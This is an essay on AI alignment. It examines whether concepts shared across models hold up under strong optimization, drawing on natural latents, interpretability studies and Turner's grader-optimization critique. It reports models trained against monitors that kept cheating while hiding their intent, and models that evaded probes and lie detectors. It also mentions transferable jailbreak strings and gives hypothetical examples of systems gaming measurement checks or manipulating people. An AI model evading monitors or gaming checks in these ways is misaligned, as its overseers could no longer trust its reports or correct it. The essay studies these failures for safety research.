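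Features that count as shared between models may still represent different concepts. Two random directions in a large network have a cosine similarity near zero, so a similarity of 0.7 shows a real relation, but the directions are still about 45 degrees apart. In the apple example, the turned variable w₁ has a similarity of 0.71 to ripeness, so it would barely count as a match, even though maximizing it did not give the ripest apples.

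Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had any feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. This average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the networks and numbers of features differ and the matching rule here is looser.

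Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details, and automatic descriptions of them mentioned parts of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. This is encouraging for linking definitions to stable features. But the tests measured average effects, and unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones. A feature for a rare event, such as an attempt to deceive a supervisor, could have little effect on average predictions but still matter a great deal for safety.

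Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activations, although their individual directions differ, just as the axes of the two apple models differ. A researcher could hope to find that region again in another run, but not any particular direction.

In both studies the underlying network is the same, so the disagreement comes from the tool used to read it and does not show that separately trained networks have different features. Huh and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Dravid and colleagues, who found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

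### Comparisons with people

A link also has to match human concepts, and here too the evidence is mostly about geometry. Huh and colleagues compared four arrangements of colours and found that they were roughly the same. One was a standard colour scale designed so that equal steps look equally different to people, one came from which colours occur near each other in small photographs, and two came from language models. Abdou and colleagues had earlier found that larger language models matched human colour perception more closely.

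Comparisons between networks and brains use a weaker standard than sharing a feature. Researchers record neurons while an animal or person looks at images, then fit a formula that predicts the responses from a network's activations. They count the two representations as the same if a fitted formula can compute one from the other. Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that networks optimized to recognize objects predict responses in the higher visual cortex. According to Gröger and colleagues, fits with many variables can inflate similarity scores, and the choice of measure can change which network looks most like a brain.

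Zhang and colleagues (2018) also found that people's judgments of image similarity agree with those of networks never trained to imitate them. Shared training data may explain part of this agreement. Huh and colleagues cite work showing that training data strongly affect how well a network matches the brain, and people choose most of those data.

### Geometry, features and boundaries

None of these kinds of agreement guarantees the others. For example, rotating the apple models leaves every distance unchanged, so nearest-neighbour scores and CKA would both be 1 even though the individual variables differ.

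Two models can also share the same features but disagree about nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model and a language model both represent the angle and make of a car, but the vision model gives double weight to angle and the language model double weight to make. Car X has the same angle as a given car and differs from it by 1 in make. Car Y has the same make and differs by 1 in angle. In the vision model, X is at distance 1 and Y at distance 2, while in the language model the distances are reversed. Koepke and colleagues' low scores are therefore weak evidence that image and text models lack shared features.

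Models that agree about which items are similar can still draw the boundaries between categories differently, just as speakers of two languages can agree about which colours look alike but draw the line between blue and green in different places. Average scores also barely change because of a single unusual case. If two models agreed about 1,023 of 1,024 items and disagreed completely about the neighbours of a wax apple, the score would still be about 0.999. These studies sampled ordinary images and texts. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, test boundaries more directly.

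### An argument from physics

Some critics accept that embeddings are similar but dispute what this means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the Platonic interpretation "unmotivated" and finds it unclear what a "statistical model of reality" means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions rules out chance agreement, but it can't rule out agreement that comes from patterns in the shared data that aren't in the world, such as photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

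A further objection is that physics itself gives no single description of the world for models to converge on. Even the standard example of a natural concept, the thermodynamic description of a gas by a few averages, depends on a choice of which details to ignore. Suppose a container holds carbon dioxide made with carbon-12 on one side of a partition and with carbon-14 on the other. When the partition is removed, entropy rises for a physicist who can tell the isotopes apart but stays the same for one who can't. Both correctly predict the results of the experiments they can do.

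Theories for different scales may also fail to connect smoothly. In a singular limit, the case at the limit differs in kind from every case near it. For example, the equation εx² + x = 1 has two solutions for any small positive ε. When ε is 0.01, they are about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks, one solution approaches 1 and the other goes to minus infinity, and when ε is zero the only solution is 1. In quantum physics, two overlapping beams of particles make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. As the wavelength gets shorter, the fringes get finer but do not fade, whereas in classical physics there are no fringes. On this view, more data from more scales might produce a patchwork of models, each with its own ontology.

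The objection's simpler explanation of the evidence is that the training data come from people, who took the photographs, wrote the texts and built the instruments, nearly all at a human scale. We would expect models trained on these data to agree with each other even if some other capable minds would not.

Defenders of convergence have answers to the first two points. If two physicists can measure the same things, the same averages will predict the results for both. Wentworth makes this argument about a gas, where a few quantities such as energy and volume carry almost all the information that remains useful after a short time. As for singular limits, a detector wider than the fringes measures their average, which does approach the classical value, so a concept can be robust at one scale without a theory that covers every scale.

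They can also accept the simpler explanation. To link a definition of "apple" to an AI system, people need the system to share human-scale concepts, and a system trained on human data is the most likely to share them. The objection then applies mainly to the claim that all capable minds will converge, and to systems that go on to learn from other data. For example, a system that designs materials atom by atom may divide up "diamond" in ways that no photograph or caption would suggest. Researchers could test this by training models on measurements from very different scales and comparing them with models trained on photographs and text, although people would have designed the measuring instruments too.

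## Do shared concepts hold up under strong optimization?

An AI system and the people who gave it a goal may share a concept such as temperature or colour, but their agreement may not hold when the system optimizes strongly for that goal. The evidence for it comes from ordinary situations, and the theorems on natural latents apply to one distribution of observables. A system that pursues a goal changes that distribution by acting, and may also search for rare cases with large errors that the average error hides.

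### A gas with two temperatures

Suppose a system's goal is to warm the gas in a sealed container by 10 degrees. The gas starts in equilibrium, so Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent hold to a good approximation. People read the temperature from a thermometer in one corner. This reading is an excellent measure of the temperature of the whole gas, because every part would give the same reading.

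The corner contains a thousandth of the gas. If the system puts an insulating wall around it and heats only that part, it needs about a thousandth of the energy it would take to heat all the gas. The thermometer shows a rise of 10 degrees, while the rest of the gas is as cold as before. Getting the reading with the least energy therefore means destroying the equilibrium that made the reading reliable.

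This doesn't require the system and the people to disagree. Both could know that the gas now has two temperatures, but "the temperature of the gas" no longer refers to a single quantity. Suppose the system controls the left and right halves separately, and each is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures. A record of both temperatures contains 8 bits and is an exact mediator. Each half leaves 4 bits of the record undetermined, so the theorem's guarantee allows another model's mediator to leave up to 4 + 4 = 8 bits undetermined, which is the whole record. Because the halves are now independent, only a constant can be determined from either half alone.

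Sometimes the concept is only partly lost. If the system keeps the left half exactly 60 degrees warmer than the right, each half's temperature still determines the other's, so a natural latent exists and carries over to other models. But an order to bring the gas to 300 kelvin could now mean the left half, the right half or the average, and whoever gave the order didn't consider which.

### A bicycle repainted patch by patch

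People can judge a bicycle's colour from 11 patches by going with the majority. If each patch has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong colour, at least six must be wrong to mislead them, which happens about once in 2.3 billion cases.

Now suppose a system has to turn a blue bicycle red, and it knows which 11 of the bicycle's 1,000 patches people will check. It paints six of those red, so most of the checked patches are red while 994 of the 1,000 are still blue. The 1-in-2.3-billion figure was calculated for errors that fall at random, but here the system chose where to put them. If it then gave every patch its own random colour, one patch would no longer help to predict another, and the bicycle would have no overall colour.

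People can make this harder by choosing the 11 patches at random after the painting is finished. The system would then have to paint about three-quarters of the bicycle for a 97% chance of passing. Alice and Bob take the same precaution in quantum key distribution when they choose their inputs privately and at random. Random choice works against local fakes, but a red lamp over the bicycle would make every patch look red, and no choice of patches would reveal it.

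### What an average leaves out

Even when the distribution stays the same, the theorems limit only the average uncertainty about a concept. An average of 0.001 bits could mean that the concept is perfectly clear in 999 cases out of 1,000 and completely unclear, with a full bit of uncertainty, in the remaining one.

As in the example of one overrated plan among a million, the risk grows as the system searches more plans. If an ordinary plan has probability p of leading to a situation where the concept fails, a system that picks the best of n such plans picks a bad one with probability at most n · p. Unlike the 2ε bound, this bound weakens as n grows.

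The same arithmetic applies to differences between two agents' predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask what happens to their guarantee when the predictions match only approximately. A commenter noted that in the post's example, 50 bits of evidence, a fairly small update, are enough to turn one agent's distribution into the other's. Another replied that this may be appropriate, since one clever experiment can rightly change which concepts a neuroscientist uses to predict the brain. That is a good answer for a scientist, who wants the best concepts for the evidence, but less reassuring for someone who has tied a goal to the old concept. Choosing the best of 2⁵⁰ plans (about a million billion) can also make an outcome likely when its probability was 1 in 2⁵⁰.

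### Attacks that carry over between models

Convergence can even help an attacker. Adversarial examples for image classifiers often differ from ordinary pictures by too little for people to notice. Researchers have known for over a decade that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained separately. An attacker can therefore search for errors in a substitute model and use them against a system whose internals the attacker has never seen. Similar attacks work on language models. Searches on openly available models have found strings of apparent nonsense that make those models comply with harmful requests, and some of these strings also worked on commercial models.

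In 2019, a group at MIT investigated why altered images that fool one classifier often fool others. They changed photographs slightly until a classifier mislabeled them, for instance by classifying a dog as a cat. They then relabeled the photographs to match these mistakes and trained a new classifier on them alone. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new classifier recognized unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, although people don't rely on them.

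Separately trained classifiers had thus converged on the same real feature, which helped them predict. An attacker could also use it to make them classify a picture of a dog as a cat, so a feature may be unsafe to optimize even if it predicts well and different classifiers agree on it.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models. Transfer works better between similar models, and it is harder to make a second model give one particular wrong answer than to make it give any wrong answer. There is also some evidence for optimism, because classifiers trained on adversarial examples tend to rely on features closer to the ones people use. Altering a picture until such a classifier changes its answer often makes the picture look like the new class to people as well. One forum commenter concluded that a diamond maximizer with an equally robust concept of diamond should make real diamonds.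 But this kind of training usually covers only small changes of a type that the developers chose, whereas a diamond maximizer could rearrange matter without those limits.

### Training against a monitor

Researchers have also optimized models against monitors meant to detect a concept such as cheating or deception. In 2025, a group at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while another model read its reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. With enough optimization pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intent in its reasoning.

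In other experiments that year, language models trained against probes learned to evade those that score one word at a time, and the evasion carried over to other probes of the same type. Probes that take a whole answer into account were harder to evade. Training with a lie detector made models more honest if the detector was accurate enough or a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Otherwise, the model could learn to lie in ways the detector missed.

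These results are a reason for caution about using several monitors, a common remedy, because the more models converge, the less we can assume that their errors are independent. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, only 0.01% of bad plans get past both. If they have learned the same feature with the same blind spot, 1% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing.

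### Agreement on the wrong concept

Models can also agree on a clear concept that isn't the one people meant. A system that predicts human ratings needs to know what looks good to people, so many such systems should share that concept. Discussing natural latents, a commenter on one of Wentworth's posts argued that even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" may be one too, and someone still has to tell the two apart inside the model. The commenter guessed that training would favour whichever concept the network represents with larger activations, because the change to each weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If so, the outcome would depend on how often the training data required each concept, and there is no general reason to expect that to favour the right one.

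In the vault example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the cameras show the diamond" are nearly identical concepts, because on ordinary days the diamond is almost always where the cameras show it. They can separate quickly when a skilled thief arrives and the system searches for plans after which the cameras still show the diamond. If one plan in a million protects the real diamond and 100 in a million fake the picture, about 99% of the plans that pass the camera check lose the diamond. This figure would be the same no matter how many models agreed on both concepts.

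People may also share a concept only because they have similar limitations. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes grants that useful concepts can depend on limited knowledge. An observer who tracked every particle would not need the concept of temperature. One might similarly define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means, but this definition can't distinguish manipulation from advice. If an AI system brainwashed a man into wanting paperclips and he carried out a clever plan to get them, he would fit the definition as well as anyone does.

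Byrnes also considers the reply that people manage well enough with a confused concept. The Moon seems to follow a person walking at night, yet someone with that illusion can still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA, because the calculation leaves the illusion out. Byrnes fears that an AI system would treat manipulation the same way. It would plan its conversations with an accurate model of the listener, and the concept of manipulation, which belongs to a cruder model, would not restrain it. People who are good at influencing others already tend to think of what they do as inspiration or leadership.

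This is a conjecture about minds that nobody has built, and a commenter on the essay raised a case against it. Someone who plans to buy food might set a reminder, but does not seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they are hungrier and buy more. When people plan, they seem to distinguish between helping their future selves and tampering with them. If every capable planner needs that distinction, it may be more robust than Byrnes thinks. But as with Wentworth's argument about subgoals, a planner could make the distinction for itself without applying it to other people.

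### Choosing concepts that last

One reply to all this is to use only concepts whose conditions survive optimization. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) offers a formal test. Suppose several distributions P₁, P₂ and so on describe the same observables in different circumstances, and someone mixes them with weights α₁, α₂ and so on:

P(X) = α₁P₁(X) + α₂P₂(X) + …

If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each of the distributions. This is plausible because a mixture with all its weight on P₁ is just P₁. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. A commenter gave the example of averaging several models of share prices that all have a market factor. If the average also includes a model that returns random prices, the market factor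 will not pass the test.

For the gas, P₁ could describe equilibrium and P₂ the gas with a heated corner. Temperature is natural over P₁ only, so the test correctly rejects it. But somebody had to think of P₂. A system that is better at planning than its developers may create circumstances they didn't include in the test.

Physics can help to find lasting concepts. Wentworth and Lorell describe processes in which one part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest gets scrambled. The lasting part is then approximately a natural latent between the early and late states. Their example is the average energy of a gas. But a system with a goal usually acts to change something, and once it heats the gas, the early energy no longer determines the late energy. Optimization cannot disturb a quantity that the system has no way to change, but that quantity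 is also useless as a target.

A lasting concept is more useful if its signs are hard to produce without the real thing. Jewellers used to tell diamonds from imitations with a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. The probe worked on glass and cubic zirconia, but then manufacturers began to sell moissanite, a form of silicon carbide that conducts heat well enough to pass. A test that also measured density and how the crystal scatters X-rays would be much harder to fool. If making diamond is the easiest way to pass all the tests, harder optimization produces more diamond. Simple materials may meet this standard, but happiness probably doesn't, because a powerful system could produce each of its usual signs separately, without making anyone happy.

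### Recomputing the concept

Another reply is to let the concept change with the world, as scientists often do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, phlogisticated air counted as a kind until Lavoisier's chemical revolution, and a change in the world itself may also change its kinds. Natural latents can change in the same way. When water freezes into a single crystal, distant parts of it come to share a lattice direction, which liquid water does not have. Recalculating the natural latent after the freeze would reveal this new variable.

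But a system can then influence what its goal refers to. Suppose the goal is to raise whatever quantity the two halves of a container have in common. At first this is the temperature. The system could insulate the halves from each other and put a screen in each, with both screens always showing the same number. That number would then be the quantity the halves have in common, and the system could easily raise it to a million. If the developers instead fix the definition in advance, the system can go back to heating one corner.

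Byrnes describes a slower version of the same problem. A system might aim both to maximize people's pleasure and to follow social norms. It could obey the norms at every step while gradually shifting them towards whatever gives the most pleasure, perhaps without intending to. If it kept recomputing the norms, it would detect no violation. Forbidding the system to influence people doesn't solve the problem, because even telling them true facts can change what they want.

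Developers could compromise by letting the system act in short stages and checking the concept after each. Suppose the concept misclassifies a plan with probability at most one in a million, and the system chooses among 100 plans at each stage. By the n · p bound, the risk of choosing a misclassified plan is at most 1 in 10,000 per stage, and at most 10% over 1,000 stages. This improves on an unlimited search, but the one-in-a-million figure has to remain true while the system changes the world. The checks also have to detect when the concept has gone wrong, which is hardest for the concepts that most need checking.

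### An agent that does not search for its own mistakes

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the premise that a link must withstand every input. In several essays from 2022, he imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about plans she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself.

A boy who cares about his mother's ratings of his plans has a reason to study her errors. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, and so rates plans that involve the teacher a little too highly, the boy will spend more time near the teacher. A superintelligent version of him would look for whatever argument or string of symbols made her give the highest possible rating. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such tricks, because a plan that fools his mother or himself doesn't involve any work.

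Turner calls the first design "grader optimization" and thinks it would fail even for goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a system as intelligent as the grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He also compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Either would make a great many diamonds if they became superintelligent, but a system that aims for a high estimate of the number of diamonds would probably make none.

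His alternative is an agent that uses its values to guide its planning. In his sketch, it starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, and adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It also makes predictions about its own thinking, and avoids a line of thought if it expects that something would trick it into a bad plan and so lead to fewer diamonds.

This reply weakens step 5 of the numbered objection, which assumes that the process searches hard enough to find the link's errors. If one change in a million would mislead the agent, 200 rounds of five changes carry a risk of at most 0.1%, whereas a search through every possible plan is certain to find the misleading ones. The bound assumes that the source of the changes doesn't favour the errors. A critic of Turner's essays made this point, noting that an agent that considers only two or three plans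 is no safer unless we know how it came up with them.

Turner accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes. In one commenter's example, the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner claims only that the boy doesn't go looking for such mistakes.

The more serious difficulty is that the agent's concept may differ from ours. Developers might accidentally reward an agent for plans that produce pictures of diamonds, or for the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The critic imagines an agent trained in the second way eventually filling the universe with clear quartz. It wouldn't be fooling itself, because quartz is exactly what it wants. Turner replies that values consist of many small influences on decisions and don't need to be perfect. For example, someone who stopped salivating at the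 word "candy" would still like candy. This reply is convincing when a value has lost a few of those influences, but the quartz-making agent values something other than diamonds.

A sincere search can also magnify a small difference between two concepts. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 manufacturing processes to find the cheapest way to make diamond. Some of them produce diamond-like carbon, a coating material in which only some of the atoms are bonded as they are in diamond. If the agent's concept of diamond includes this material and ours does not, the agent will choose one of those processes if it is the cheapest. The agent with the turned apple model lost ripeness in the same way.

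Turner's argument is about what a trained agent aims for, and he explicitly sets aside the training process. But training is also a search, and it reinforces whatever the reward scores highly. The language models that invented details about nonexistent towns could learn to do so without wanting to fool their reward model, because training against its errors was enough. A link that developers use to shape an agent's values therefore has to hold up in the cases that training explores. This is a much weaker requirement than holding up against every plan a superintelligent system could think of, and developers can examine some of the cases that arise in training before it ends.
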